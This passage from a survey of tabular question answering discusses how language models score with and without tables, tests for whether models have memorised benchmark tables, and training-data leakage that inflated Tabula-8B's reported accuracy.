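| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 35.9% | 11.9% | 7.4% |
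| GPT-3.5, not fine-tuned | 42.1% | 16.5% | 7.0% |

All five models relied on the table for most of their correct answers. They also did better with a damaged table than with none. The remaining cells may narrow down the possible answers, or help a model recognise a table it has seen before.

TAPEX answered only 9.7% of the TAT-QA questions correctly with the full table, but it still answered 5.4% correctly without the needed cells. Every question that TAPEX or OmniTab got right without those cells had the answer "2019". The models had apparently learned during fine-tuning that this was a common answer.

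Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, compared how models not fine-tuned on tables handle Wikipedia tables and less familiar ones. When given no table, the larger models answered about 6% of WikiTableQuestions correctly, compared with about 1% of TAT-QA and none of a benchmark built on scientific tables. The researchers suggest that familiarity with Wikipedia inflates scores on WikiTableQuestions.

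### Tests for memorised tables

A model may have seen a benchmark's tables during training. Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) developed four tests for this in *Elephants Never Forget* and concluded that language models had trained on many popular datasets. In one test, the model receives the first rows of a table and has to continue it. In the others, it has to produce a single row, a missing value, or the first token of a row. A model that could add the Night Ferry row after reading the two rows above it would almost certainly have seen the Films table before.

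A model can know a table well without being able to reproduce it exactly. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses multiple-choice questions with five options, in which the model either fills in hidden cells or picks the real row from among four fakes. The paper repeats the questions on three altered versions of the table: one with each column's values redrawn at random, one with the values exchanged within columns, and one with names and categories replaced by codes.

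They found signs of earlier exposure in four of eight public datasets, including Adult, a widely used set of census records. On the older test, six models reproduced none of Adult's rows in 250 attempts, but every model they list did better than chance on the new test.

A model could beat chance on the original table just by knowing which values are typical. On the Titanic passenger data, accuracy stayed fairly high when the experimenters randomly redrew columns, so this kind of general knowledge explained part of the result. Accuracy dropped much further when they exchanged the values or replaced the names. Silvestri and colleagues also note that a negative result can't show that a model has never seen a table, and that they didn't measure how much exposure raises scores.

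Fine-tuning on tables can expose a model to the test data. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on about 4 million tables to predict one column of a row from the others. It scored 99.6% on a dataset about women's employment, but all 753 test rows were in its training data, labels included, under slightly different column names. Eight of the ten datasets on which it did best had some form of leakage.

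Any search for matching rows would miss one of those leaks. The task was to name the weekday of an exercise session from its date, and the exercise records weren't found in the training data. But 844 records from unrelated tables contained both 30 November 2021 and "Tuesday". The model could have memorised that the date was a Tuesday without seeing the test table, much as it might learn Ana Ruiz's birthplace from another source.

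Gorla and Puduppully also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general instructions with no tables, and report that it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy on classification tasks (58.6% against 63.5%). That percentage makes the two models look closer than they are, because always guessing the most common category would have scored about 57%, or 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. The model trained without tables beat that baseline by 1.6 points and Tabula-8B beat it by 6.5, although much of Tabula-8B's gain came from datasets with leakage.

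These tasks involve single rows, so they don't show how much leakage affects multi-hop questions. For Wikipedia tables, the scores of 3% to 9% without a table are weak evidence that memory contributes little, because they come from older models and the test can miss memorised tables. A question such as "How many album entries are there?" doesn't identify its table, so even a model that had memorised the table couldn't answer without some of it in the prompt. The same model might recognise the table from its first rows and recall the rest. Changing a few values while leaving the table recognisable would test for this. RSAT's three benchmarks all use Wikipedia tables, so the same edits would help to show whether its models use the cells they cite.
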